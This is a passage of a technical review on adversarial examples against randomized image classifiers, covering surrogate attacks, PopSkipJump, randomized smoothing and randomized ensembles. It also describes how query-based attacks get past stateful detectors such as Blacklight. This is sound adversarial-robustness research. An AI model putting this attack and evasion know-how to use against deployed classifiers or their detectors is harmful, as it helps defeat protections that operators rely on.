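Researchers could separate these causes with a fixed-seed copy of the target, like those that Lucas and colleagues made. They could train one surrogate on labels from the random network and another on labels from the copy, then test the images from each surrogate on both the random network and the copy. Comparing results between the surrogates would measure the harm from noisy labels, and comparing results between the two targets would measure the effect of the fresh draw.

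### Why coarser attacks transfer better

Carlini–Wagner stops just past the surrogate's boundary, whereas BIM keeps changing the image up to its cap. When Tan and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 ResNet18 directly, Carlini–Wagner moved images an average L2 distance of 0.24, while BIM with a cap of 32/255 moved them 2.9, about 12 times as far.

Suppose a linear surrogate and a linear target have equal margins and gradient norms, and the cosine between their gradients is 0.5. In the direction of the attack, the target's boundary is then twice as far away as the surrogate's. A Carlini–Wagner image gets only halfway there, whereas a perturbation 12 times the surrogate's minimum would cross even with a cosine of 0.1. Deterministic targets have this problem too. With a stochastic target, however, even a perfect surrogate would lead Carlini–Wagner to an image on the expected boundary, where only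 about half of submissions succeed.

Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, provide a clear illustration. Their target was an MNIST network with random feature nullification, a defence that sets half of the pixels to zero, chosen afresh for every query. In one test, they trained four conventional networks on MNIST without querying the target, and attacked all four together with different limits on the size of the change. They then submitted each image 100 times:

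| Average L2 distance | Images that fooled the target more than 50 times | More than 70 times | More than 90 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1.7 | 26% | 16% | 1% |
| About 3.4 | 84% | 54% | 30% |
| About 6.2 | 93% | 88% | 81% |

With the smallest changes, a quarter of the images crossed the expected boundary, but almost none went far enough past it to fool the target reliably. With the largest changes, most images fooled the target nearly every time, even though the attacker had learned nothing about its randomness. But a distance of 6.2 is a very large change to an MNIST digit, about what the Boundary Attack of Chen and colleagues still needed after 1,000 queries.

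Tan and colleagues' modified Carlini–Wagner attack, which must also fool the surrogate on rotated and shifted copies, shows the same dependence on distance. On MNIST, the modification raised the average distance in their direct attack on ResNet18 from 0.7 to 4.6. The surrogate attack's success rate rose from 4.7% to 58.3% against the LeNet version and from 3.0% to 23.4% against the stochastic binarized network. On CIFAR-10, the average distance in the direct attack rose only from 0.24 to 0.34, and the surrogate attack's success rates rose by about one percentage point or less.

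The surrogate test didn't include a conventional target, but comparing its perturbation size with another study's also provides a rough substitute. Papernot and colleagues attacked their own deterministic MNIST network through a surrogate with the same architecture. Pixel changes of up to 0.25 fooled it on only 22% of images, while changes of up to 0.5 fooled it on 85%. Tan and colleagues capped BIM at 32/255, or about 0.125, and their surrogate images succeeded on 39% and 42% of submissions to the two stochastic MNIST networks. Their attack took 100 steps instead of one and started from many more seeds, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But a success rate of about 40% at half the 0.25 limit doesn't suggest that the stochastic targets were unusually hard to fool.

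### Stochastic surrogates

Tan and colleagues suspected that a deterministic surrogate does badly because it can't represent the variation in a stochastic target's boundary. They therefore trained the LeNet version of the binary stochastic network as a surrogate and used it to attack the stochastic binarized network and MCSEFRON, the single-layer spiking network. These attacks succeeded more often than those built on the ResNet18 surrogate in every comparison except BIM against the stochastic binarized network on CIFAR-10.

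The improvement extended to MCSEFRON, which isn't random, so matching the target's randomness can't be the whole explanation. Tan and colleagues suggest that a stochastic surrogate keeps the perturbations from becoming too small. The results of Däubener and Fischer suggest that it also makes the final perturbation depend less on the peculiarities of any one network, because each step of the attack uses a new draw of the surrogate and the perturbation has to work on many slightly different networks. A Bayesian surrogate should help in the same way.

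Hashemi and colleagues found a similar benefit from using several surrogates against a deterministic target. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network defended by thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a string of bits and so blocks the gradient. The average L2 distance fell from about 3.5 with one surrogate to 2.8 with four surrogates trained on different amounts of noise, and the attack with four succeeded on every image.

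Tan and colleagues' comparison is confounded. The two surrogates had different architectures, and the stochastic one trained for 20 epochs per round instead of 10. More importantly, Tan and colleagues submitted only images that had fooled the surrogate on more than 75% of 100 passes. Any image that fools a deterministic surrogate once passes this test, but for a stochastic surrogate the test removes images close to the expected boundary, which are also the least likely to transfer. Some of the stochastic surrogate's advantage may therefore come from this selection. A deterministic LeNet surrogate with a similar requirement that images lie well past its boundary would have been a better control.

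### Variance Mimicking

Tan and colleagues' second remedy, Variance Mimicking, changes how the attacker trains a stochastic surrogate. For each batch of training images, the attacker calculates each pixel's variance across the batch, makes 10 copies of the batch, and adds Gaussian noise with that variance to each copy. The attacker then uses the target to label all the noisy images and trains the surrogate on the expanded batch. Tan and colleagues report a higher success rate than with ordinary training of the same surrogate in all but two cases, and call the method the most successful of their black-box attacks.

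Despite its name, the method measures the effect of the added noise together with the target's randomness. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 typically vary between pictures by about a quarter of the full range, so the added noise is about twice the largest change that BIM could make. Noise of that size would change many labels even if the target were deterministic. Tan and colleagues add it because a hard label might not change under a small perturbation, but they also note that an attacker can detect randomness by sending the same image several times. The method also obtains ten labels for each training image, so without a comparison at an equal number of queries, the improvement could come from the additional labels.

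Noisy training images can help a surrogate for reasons unrelated to randomness in the target. Hashemi and colleagues trained two surrogates of a deterministic MNIST network, one with noisy copies of the images and one with exact copies. Attacks needed an average L2 distance of 1.57 with the first surrogate and 3.10 with the second. A direct white-box attack needed 1.25, so the noise removed most of the disadvantage of using a surrogate. They argue that noisy copies let the surrogate learn how the target's scores change around each image.

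They then used this method against random feature nullification. They added seven levels of noise to the MNIST test images, which gave 70,000 queries, and trained the surrogate to reproduce the target's raw scores. Both attacks in the table could change each pixel by up to 0.25:

| Submissions out of 100 that must fool the target | Surrogate trained on noisy images | Attack of Papernot and colleagues |
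|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | 94% | 47% |
| More than 70 | 92% | 33% |
| More than 90 | 75% | 20% |

The two attacks aren't directly comparable. Hashemi and colleagues' attack uses the target's scores instead of labels and tests candidate images on the target as it runs, so it can detect when a perturbation is large enough. Papernot and colleagues' attack takes a single step without this check.

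Those checks may matter more than the labels used in training. Defense-GAN, another random defence, replaces each image with a similar one from a generative model, which it finds by searching from random starting points. Hashemi and colleagues attacked it with a surrogate trained on very noisy digits with their correct labels. By testing candidates on the target, the attack found an image for each of 100 digits that fooled Defense-GAN three times in a row. This result overstates how reliable the images are, because an image that works half the time passes this test once in eight tries, and the attack can try many candidates. But noisy labels from the target could not have hindered the surrogate's training, because it used none of them.

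### Surrogates and hidden gradients

A surrogate attack can also do better than a white-box attack if the target's gradients are misleading. Papernot and colleagues found this with an MNIST network trained on adversarial examples with pixel changes of 0.15. Attacks allowed changes of 0.3 succeeded on 10% of images using the target's gradients and on 39% using a surrogate's. When the network was trained on changes of 0.3 instead, both attacks succeeded on about 1%. Training on the smaller changes had mainly made the gradients less useful to an attacker, while training on the larger ones had actually made the network harder to fool with changes of 0.3.

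The stochastic networks of Tan and colleagues don't show this pattern. White-box BIM did better than surrogate BIM against both stochastic targets, and Tan and colleagues say that Variance Mimicking didn't outperform their white-box attacks either. Poor gradients are therefore a somewhat less likely reason why the networks resisted white-box BIM on MNIST, although surrogate BIM would also have had a low success rate if the surrogate had learned the wrong directions.

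## Does the advantage survive an attacker who allows for the noise?

An attacker who treats every answer as a random draw can recover most of what the noise hides, usually by making more queries. Researchers showed this for white-box attacks in 2018 and for hard-label attacks in 2021, though not on the stochastic networks of Tan and colleagues. The remaining protection depends on how many queries the attacker can make and whether anyone notices them.

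### Averaging over the randomness in white-box attacks

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR machine-learning conference that were meant to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning the attacker's gradients were missing, wrong or random, so following them didn't lead to an adversarial image. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, within the limits each defence's designers had set.

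Against random defences they used a method called Expectation over Transformation. The attacker wants the gradient of the target's average output, and this equals the average of the gradients from single passes:

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

Here t is a random change that the defence makes to the image x, and f is the network. At each step, the attacker draws several values of t, computes a gradient for each and moves the image along their average. The attacker has to know how the defence draws its random values, but not which values it will draw next. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% both for a defence that randomly resizes images (on ImageNet) and for one that randomly drops activations (on CIFAR-10), with no pixel value changed by more than 0.031.

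According to *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), reviewers of new stochastic defences now expect such checks, including for networks with random weights or activations. Tan and colleagues' white-box attacks probably met this standard in part. Their stochastic networks averaged ten passes per answer. If the attack code differentiated that average, each BIM step used the mean of ten gradients.

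Averaging gradients over many passes can't help if no pass has a useful gradient, as with a unit that jumps between 0 and 1. Athalye and colleagues handled such components by running them unchanged in the forward pass and replacing them with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. This generalises the straight-through estimator, the substitute gradient that Tan and colleagues used to train their binary stochastic networks.

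An attacker who ignores the randomness can also overstate a success. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that researchers should judge a random defence by its expected output, and average enough passes to be confident of that output before counting an image as adversarial. Earlier evaluations had typically used one pass or about 10 to 30. Many of the images the Boundary Attack accepts from a noisy target would not count by this standard. The standard suits a comparison of decision boundaries, although a real attacker may need only one lucky submission.

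Some random defences can be broken without an adaptive attack. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues report that most defences that randomly transform the input have too little randomness to withstand standard attacks such as projected gradient descent, a close relative of BIM. This matches what Tan and colleagues found with BIM, although the randomness in their defence is inside the network. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which breaks other defences, similarly concludes that adding randomness rarely helps unless it has a principled role. But Gao acknowledged in slides presenting the 2022 work that stochastic pre-processing still makes black-box attacks harder. A black-box attacker has no gradients to average and needs a query for every piece of information.

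### PopSkipJump's search for the boundary

PopSkipJump, by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, is a version of HopSkipJump for targets that give random answers. It keeps the cycle of finding the boundary, estimating the gradient there and stepping along that gradient. But it replaces the binary search, which a single wrong label can ruin, with a statistical estimate.

The attack looks at the line between an adversarial image, at x = 0, and the original, at x = 1. It assumes that the probability p of receiving the original's class follows an S-shaped curve along this line:

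p(x) = ε + (1 − 2ε) · σ(s(x − z)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−4u))

The centre z is the point where the target is as likely as not to return the original's class. If only one other class is plausible, z lies on the expected boundary. The steepness s measures how quickly the answers change there, and ε is the flip rate that remains far from the boundary. When s is infinite, the curve is a step with constant label noise on both sides. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues plotted the actual probabilities along search lines and found curves of roughly this shape for almost every image they checked. On CIFAR-10 the curves were closer to steps.

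The attacker starts each search with a set of possible combinations of z, s and ε, all equally likely. On MNIST, 101 values of z, 31 of s and 2 of ε give 6,262 combinations. After each answer from the target, the attacker updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of combinations that made that answer likely. The attacker then queries the position where the answer should reveal most about the three unknowns.

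In the earlier example of a spoiled binary search, the boundary was at 0.7, measured from the adversarial image. A wrong "adversarial" label at 0.75 sent HopSkipJump to search between 0.75 and 1, and it could not return below 0.75. With a sharp boundary and ε = 10%, the same label is nine times as likely if the boundary lies above 0.75 as if it lies at 0.7, so it shifts PopSkipJump's odds by a factor of nine in the wrong direction. One correct label at the same point cancels that shift, and a second shifts the odds by a factor of nine towards the true position.

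The attacker stops searching when more precision would no longer save more queries than it uses. About every ten queries, the attack uses its latest information about the boundary to recalculate how many probes the gradient estimate will need. The search ends if the last ten search queries have reduced that number by ten or fewer.

PopSkipJump also drops HopSkipJump's test of whether each new image is adversarial. Under noise, that test would take many queries, and the attack can skip it because the attack mainly needs a good direction from the original image. PopSkipJump instead extends the search line beyond the new image by half the line's length, which makes the boundary more likely to lie somewhere in the middle of the line.

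The attack returns its estimates of the curve along with the image. An attacker can use the estimates to decide how far past the boundary to move the image. If s = 10 and ε = 0, moving the image past the centre by about 7% of the line's length makes the target misclassify it on 95% of submissions.

### How many probes a noisy target requires

PopSkipJump keeps HopSkipJump's gradient estimate, which averages the directions of random probes after multiplying each by the answer, +1 or −1. Suppose that the image has d pixel values and the attacker sends n probes, whose components are standard normal values before scaling. The part of the average that lies along the true gradient tends towards a fixed number α. The average also has d − 1 components in other directions, which are pure chance. Each has a variance of 1/n, so together they have a squared length of about (d − 1)/n. The cosine of the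 angle between the estimate and the true gradient is then roughly

C ≈ α / √(α² + (d − 1)/n)

Solving for n gives the number of probes needed for a chosen quality:

n ≈ C²(d − 1) / (α²(1 − C²))

C is the expected cosine, so 1 means a perfect estimate. α, the average product of the answer and the probe's component along the gradient, measures how much an answer reveals about the gradient's direction. PopSkipJump calculates the C that HopSkipJump would achieve against a deterministic target in the same round. It then puts that C and the noisy target's α into the formula and sends the resulting number of probes.

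For a sharp boundary with the probes centred on it, and labels that flip equally often in both directions at rate ε, α is (1 − 2ε) · √(2/π). Without noise this is about 0.80, and 100 probes in the first round on MNIST then give a cosine of about 0.27, or an angle of 74°. HopSkipJump can work with such poor estimates because it makes many of them. Noise multiplies α by 1 − 2ε, so reaching the same cosine takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many probes. That is 1.23 times as many at a flip rate of 5%, 1.56 times at 10%, 4 times at 25% and 100 times at 45%. At 50% the labels carry no information about the boundary, so no number of probes is enough.

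The measured results from the MNIST label-noise test agree with these figures only roughly:

| Labels changed | Predicted increase, symmetric flips | Median queries | Measured increase | Median border distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 14,270 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 1.23 | 17,856 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 1.56 | 17,931 | 1.26 | 0.65 |

One reason is that the flips in this test weren't symmetric, since the noise rarely turned an adversarial answer into the original's class. If we allow for this, the formula predicts increases of 1.12 and 1.27. The second figure now fits well, but the first is too low.

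The rest of the mismatch probably comes from how PopSkipJump estimates the noise. The attack isn't given the true flip rate, and its grid had only two values for it, apparently 0% and 10%. An estimate that blends those two could easily be about the same for 5% noise as for 10%.

The exact number of probes doesn't seem to matter much. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues multiplied HopSkipJump's probes per round by up to five on a deterministic network, the distance reached with the same total number of queries hardly changed. They conclude that their formulas aren't essential to the attack's success. The error-tolerant search and longer probes are more likely to explain it.

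### Gradual boundaries cost more than random labels

A constant flip rate is mild noise for this attacker, because the answers still change sharply at the boundary. Networks whose probabilities change gradually can take far more probes to attack. If s is the steepness of the probability curve, β is the standard deviation of a probe's movement towards or away from the boundary, and the curve is nearly straight over that distance, then α is about 2sβ when ε is zero. Halving the steepness or the probe length halves α, which quadruples the number of probes needed.

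In the one-neuron network from earlier, the chance of class A rises by 0.5 for each unit of x, so α equals β. Estimating the gradient takes about 64 times as many probes as an equally good estimate at a sharp boundary when β is 0.1, and about 6,400 times as many when β is 0.01. The same dependence on the ratio of noise to probe size protects networks with input noise.

The attacker's best response is again to lengthen the probes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that on deterministic networks they could lengthen HopSkipJump's probes by several orders of magnitude without making the attack worse. They set the probe length to about 28% of the current distance to the original image for MNIST and 18.5% for CIFAR-10, which makes the probes roughly 220 and 570 times as long as before. The curvature of the boundary limits how long the probes can be.

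Simon-Gabriel and colleagues added majority voting to HopSkipJump, repeating each query more and more times until the attack matched PopSkipJump's border distance. Even at low noise, HopSkipJump needed several orders of magnitude more queries in total. They traced this to its short probes. Longer probes improved its performance greatly, although PopSkipJump still needed far fewer queries. Much of the apparent robustness of random targets to HopSkipJump therefore comes from a probe length chosen for deterministic ones.

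### Results against randomized networks

At 10% label noise, PopSkipJump's median border distance was 0.65 (in hundredths of a rescaled unit, as before), close to HopSkipJump's 0.61 without noise. The rise from 0.60 to 0.65 is well within the variation between images, since the 40th and 60th percentiles at 10% noise were 0.55 and 0.80.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested four kinds of noise that depend on the image, using a small convolutional network for MNIST and a larger one for CIFAR-10. Three came from applying dropout, Gaussian input noise, or random cropping and resizing at prediction time. In the fourth, the network sampled its label from its own class probabilities. With each kind, PopSkipJump's border distance after 32 rounds was nearly the same as HopSkipJump's on the undefended network, and it stayed almost constant as the noise increased. They conclude that the defences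 add almost no robustness against hard-label attacks.

This result suggests that PopSkipJump found the expected boundary despite the noise, and that the boundary was about as close to the original images as it was without the noise. If the noise had moved the boundary farther away, even a perfect attack would have returned longer distances.

PopSkipJump also did about as well as white-box attacks on networks that sampled their labels. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared it with two established gradient attacks and with a version of PopSkipJump that used the true gradients. The white-box attacks had a considerable advantage because they used the exact class probabilities rather than noisy labels.

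At high noise levels, an attack could need about a million queries for a single image, compared with about 14,000 on the deterministic MNIST network. Such an attack took a minute for MNIST and a few minutes for CIFAR-10 on the researchers' graphics processor. On a service that allowed each user 1,000 queries a day, 14,000 queries would take two weeks and a million would take almost three years.

The experiments covered only MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 500 images from each. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues always started from a deterministic network and added randomness to it. Tan and colleagues trained their networks with random units from the start, so the expected boundaries of these networks may lie elsewhere. PopSkipJump could measure how far away those boundaries are, but neither team ran it on these networks.

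The attack should in principle work on binary stochastic networks. It needs only independent answers and probabilities that change fairly smoothly along a line, and these networks give independent draws at each query. The number of queries needed is much harder to predict because it depends mainly on how steeply the class probabilities change near the expected boundary, which Tan and colleagues don't report. A researcher could measure this steepness by sending many queries at points along a few lines that cross the boundary.

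### Single and averaged answers

Tan and colleagues' attacks worked better when the target averaged its predictions over ten passes than when it used a single pass, so they advise attackers to use averaged predictions where possible.

Some of this difference would arise even if the attacks had found the same images. In the one-neuron network, an image at x = −0.4, past the expected boundary, fools a single-pass target on 70% of submissions and a target that averages ten passes on 90%. For an image at x = 0.2, which hasn't reached the boundary, the figures are 40% and 27%. Averaging makes the target follow its expected boundary more closely, so attacks that cross the boundary succeed more often and those that stop short succeed less often.

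Averaging ten passes also makes each query more informative. Close to x = 0, the chance of class A rises by 0.5 per unit of x for a single pass and by about 1.23 for an average of ten, which is about 2.5 times as steep. An attacker therefore needs only about a sixth as many probes for a gradient estimate of the same quality, by the formula above. The operator, meanwhile, must run ten passes per query instead of one.

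Against a single-pass target, an attacker could get the same steeper curve by sending each probe ten times and taking the majority. But this multiplies the queries per probe by ten and reduces the number of probes only by six. Ten different probes are a better use of ten queries than one probe repeated ten times, which helps explain why PopSkipJump outperforms repetition with voting.

An operator could make attacks harder by using a single pass instead of averaging several, but ordinary users would then get more wrong answers near the boundary, and more of their images would be labelled inconsistently. Gao's slides describe a similar conflict in stochastic pre-processing as a trade-off between robustness and invariance, where invariance means that the network gives the same answer whichever random transformation it draws. Training for invariance improves accuracy but reduces how much the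 randomness can interfere with an attack.

### The price of a query and the risk of detection

Tan and colleagues describe randomness as hardening; they say it makes attacks require more queries, not that it makes them impossible. They argue that an operator can detect these longer attacks by other means because they involve large numbers of very similar requests. On this view, a defence that raises the number of queries needed from 14,000 to a million is successful even if the attack eventually works.

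Recent work on stateful detection supports part of this argument. A stateful detector records past queries and looks for sequences that belong to an attack. The detector in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) works in two phases. It first rounds the pixel values coarsely, with a secret random offset, and compares small patches of each new image with patches from earlier ones. Once it has found at least 15 similar queries, it checks how the target's score for the first query's class changes over the sequence. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so successive scores are correlated. Frames from a security camera may look equally similar, but their scores shouldn't follow such a pattern.

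Lee and colleagues tested the detector on the first 50 queries from each of 100 attacks, 20 from each of five methods, including the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and a variant of HopSkipJump designed to avoid detection. The detector flagged all 100 sequences on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It flagged none of 300 harmless sequences, made up of unrelated pictures, camera frames and noisy copies of a single image. Blacklight, an earlier detector that uses only similarity, also caught every attack at its default settings, but on CIFAR-10 it flagged all 100 sequences of camera frames too.

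In longer streams of mixed queries, the new detector identified attacks within 20 queries on average for CIFAR-10 and 45 for ImageNet. Lee and colleagues put the usual cost of a successful attack without any defence at 20,000 to 24,000 queries for HopSkipJump and 30,000 to 35,000 for the Boundary Attack. The detector would therefore notice a typical attack before it had sent 0.3% of its queries. (The accuracy figures from these streams are hard to interpret, because Lee and colleagues define their true and false positive rates in two incompatible ways.)

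Attackers can adapt to detectors too. Lee and colleagues evaded Blacklight with a modified Boundary Attack that changes one randomly chosen pixel in every patch, so that almost no patch matches an earlier one. They also tested OARS, which finds how much random change a query needs to escape detection and builds that amount into an existing attack. With OARS, the Boundary Attack succeeded against Blacklight on 55% of ImageNet images and HopSkipJump on 35%. Neither attack succeeded within 50,000 queries against the new detector's patch comparison. However, that test used only 20 images from each dataset, and an attack designed for this detector might do better.

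Hard-label attacks are vulnerable to this kind of detection because they must send thousands of queries around a single image. PopSkipJump is no exception, and it needs even more queries when the target is noisy. Its longer probes may make the early queries look less alike, but the probes shrink as the attack approaches the original image. Lee and colleagues tested neither PopSkipJump nor a stochastic target. Random variation in such a target's scores could hide the correlation that the second phase tests for, unless the operator averages more passes for the detector than for the user.

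The operator of a conventional network can also detect attacks. If a detector stops an attack after 45 queries, it makes little difference whether the attacker would have needed 14,000 or a million. The extra queries that randomness requires matter most when detection is absent or unreliable, or when the operator simply limits how many queries each user can send.

A surrogate attack may avoid both obstacles because it spreads its training queries over many images, and the attacker crafts each adversarial image on their own computer. Lee and colleagues don't test such attacks, but they mention that an attacker might switch to a surrogate when a detector reacts too late.

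## When does randomness make the classifier itself harder to fool?

An attacker with unlimited queries can average away the noise in a target's answers, so noise that only hides the expected boundary can't protect the target indefinitely. Lasting protection requires an expected boundary that lies farther from the images. Noise can move the boundary in two ways. Averaging over noise at prediction time can change the class predicted for an image, and training with noise can produce different weights. Däubener and Fischer make a similar distinction between a guarantee, which covers every perturbation up to some length, and their angle condition, which concerns longer perturbations that fail because they point in the wrong direction.

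Whether averaging over the noise moves the classifier's boundary depends on the boundary's shape. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) prove in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that if the target adds Gaussian noise to each image, a linear classifier has the same boundary before and after averaging. The noise makes this flat boundary harder for an attacker to locate but doesn't move it, because half of the noisy copies of an image on the boundary land on each side, so the two classes still tie.

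Averaging over noise can make a classifier with a jagged boundary harder to fool. Suppose a layer of class B, 0.1 thick, cuts through class A at a distance of 0.3 from an image, and everything else nearby is A. Without noise, a perturbation of just over 0.3 changes the label. With noise of 0.5 per pixel value, at most 8% of the noisy copies of any image land in the layer, even for an image in the middle of it. The averaged prediction is therefore A everywhere nearby, so adversarial images in the layer no longer fool the classifier. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes this as smoothing out the jagged regions of the boundary. The same averaging can also erase thin regions that belong to the correct class, which lowers accuracy.

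Judging by PopSkipJump's results, the kinds of noise in those experiments moved the boundary very little.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues turned the averaging into a guarantee. Their smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of size σ to the image many times, runs an ordinary network (the base classifier) on each noisy copy and returns the class with the most votes. Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier returns the leading class on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No perturbation with an L2 norm below

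R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can then change the winner. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is the value that 90% of standard normal draws fall below, about 1.28.

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. A change of that size could alter one colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by 163/255, or all 3,072 by about 3/255 each. The guarantee holds against every attack, even if the attacker knows all the weights.

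The proof looks for the worst base classifier that could have produced the observed 90%. This turns out to be a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation. Moving the image by a distance d towards that boundary shifts the noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations, so the probability of class A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). For the example this gives:

| Length of the perturbation | Lowest possible chance of class A on a noisy copy |
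|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 30% |

The chance reaches one half at 0.64. The proof relies only on the base classifier's vote shares, so it covers networks of any size and base classifiers that are themselves random. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

The base classifier has to classify very noisy images correctly. With σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image typically has an L2 norm of 28, more than 40 times the certified radius in the example. A conventional network isn't trained on such images and may misclassify them, which would make the vote useless. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier on images with the same level of noise. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes an alternative, denoised smoothing, which avoids training a network from scratch by removing noise from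 each copy before an existing network classifies it.

Cohen and colleagues obtained these ImageNet results using the best noise level for each radius. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly, with a guarantee that the label won't change within that radius.

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
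| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.0 |

More noise increases the radius that the guarantee covers but makes the pictures harder to recognise. The guarantee also covers only the L2 norm. For example, shifting every colour value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 goes far beyond an L2 radius of 0.64.

### Why one noisy answer isn't enough

The theorem applies to the class that would win a vote over unlimited noisy answers. In the example, a single noisy answer on the unaltered image is wrong 10% of the time, so an attacker who submitted that image ten times would have a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. A perturbation just short of the certified radius could make nearly half of all single answers wrong without violating the theorem.

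The operator also has to estimate p_A from a limited number of votes. Even if all n votes agree, p_A could be somewhat below 1. Cohen and colleagues allow a 0.1% risk of error, which gives a lower bound on p_A of 0.001^(1/n). With σ = 0.5, unanimous votes then certify the following radii:

| Votes, all for one class | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.1% | 0.0015 |
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
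| 1,000 | 99.3% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 1.91 |

Tan and colleagues averaged ten passes, and ten votes would certify practically nothing even for a network with Gaussian input noise. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 votes to certify each image, which took 110 seconds on ImageNet.

Returning a label without a radius is much faster, and took 0.15 seconds with 100 votes. The classifier abstains if the vote between the two leading classes is too close, which happened on 12% of ImageNet pictures with 100 votes and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this even inside the certified radius by pushing the vote close to a tie, which forces the classifier to abstain.

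The input-noise defences discussed earlier use much weaker noise, mostly 0.02 or less. At 0.02, even 100,000 unanimous votes would certify a radius of only 0.076. The Carlini–Wagner attack moved images an average of 0.24 to fool ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, so this guarantee would rule out few successful attacks.

Smoothing doesn't need fresh noise for every query. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) analyses a classifier that draws a set of noise patterns once and takes a majority vote over those same patterns every time. If the number of patterns grows with the logarithm of the number of options open to the attacker, this deterministic classifier is very likely to have an adversarial loss close to that of the random one. Consistent with this, both versions of randomized smoothing were about equally robust in Lucas and colleagues' fixed-seed test. The protection comes from pooling many noisy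 copies, and the attacker gains little from knowing which copies the target will use.

### Choosing a classifier at random

The target can instead pick one network at random from a small set for each query and return that network's answer without taking a vote. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) argue in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that this can beat any deterministic classifier.

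Pinot and colleagues treat two-class classification as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker knows the classifier and the distribution of the data, and can move each image by a limited distance. The attacker gains from every error but loses λ, between 0 and 1, for each image altered (in another version, the penalty depends on distance). They justify this penalty by limits on computing power or the risk of detection. They prove that no pair of deterministic strategies is stable. Whatever classifier the defender picks, a different one does better against the attacker's best response.

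Their second theorem shows that a defender can improve on any deterministic classifier by mixing it with a second one, chosen as the best reply to the optimal attack on the first. Suppose λ is 0.2 and the target uses the original classifier 90% of the time. Against the original classifier alone, an altered image that fools it scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the attacker. Against the mixture, the same image scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 if it doesn't fool the second classifier. An image that fools only the second classifier scores 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the attacker has no reason to alter it. The second classifier may add mistakes on unaltered images, but the theorem shows that the defender's gain outweighs them.

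The result depends on the attacker's penalty and on measuring error as an average per submission. In a small example from Pinot and colleagues, an attacker can move 8 points across the best ordinary boundary. Adversarial training reduces this to 7. A fifty-fifty mixture reduces the expected number to 6.5, because 2 attacks always succeed and 9 succeed half the time. But an attacker who can resubmit images without penalty would eventually succeed on all 11.

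If the attacker faces no penalty for altering images, a random classifier has no advantage over deterministic ones in the two-class case. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) compares the two kinds of classifier, and the two-class case has a short proof. Let p(x) be the probability that the random classifier returns class A at image x. Each threshold t between 0 and 1 gives a deterministic classifier that returns A wherever p(x) is above t. Suppose an image belongs to A and the lowest p(x) within the attacker's reach is 0.7. The random classifier then errs on 30% of submissions. The deterministic classifier errs if t is 0.7 or higher, which is true of 30% of all thresholds. The same reasoning applies to images in class B. Averaged over thresholds, the deterministic classifiers therefore have the same error rate under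 attack as the random one, so at least one of them must be as good or better.

This argument applies to any source of randomness, including the binary stochastic networks on the two-class PCam data. It doesn't carry over directly to ten classes, and the deterministic classifier may take a lot of computation because it needs p(x) exactly. The argument fails if the attacker is penalized for each altered image, since an attack that works only part of the time still incurs the full penalty. Pinot and colleagues use this exception in their theorem.

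They also assume that the attacker doesn't randomize. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that when both sides can randomize, neither gains from moving second, and a nearly stable pair of strategies always exists. The game therefore has a well-defined value, but the proof doesn't show that ordinary training can find these strategies.

### The dispute over randomized ensembles

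Pinot and colleagues built a mixture of two networks. The first was adversarially trained, and the second was trained on adversarial images made against the first. The mixture used the first network 80% of the time. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under projected gradient descent (PGD) was 0.55, compared with 0.42 for a single adversarially trained network. Under a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack with an L2 limit of 0.8, accuracy was 0.53 for the mixture and 0.35 for the single network.

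A simple check casts doubt on the last comparison. Suppose the attacker ignores the second network, and the first is as robust as the single network. The attack then fools the first network on 65% of images. On those images, the mixture can be right at most 20% of the time, when it picks the second network. Its overall accuracy therefore can't exceed 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.48, which is below the reported 0.53. The reported attack must have missed perturbations that an attack on the first network alone would have found.

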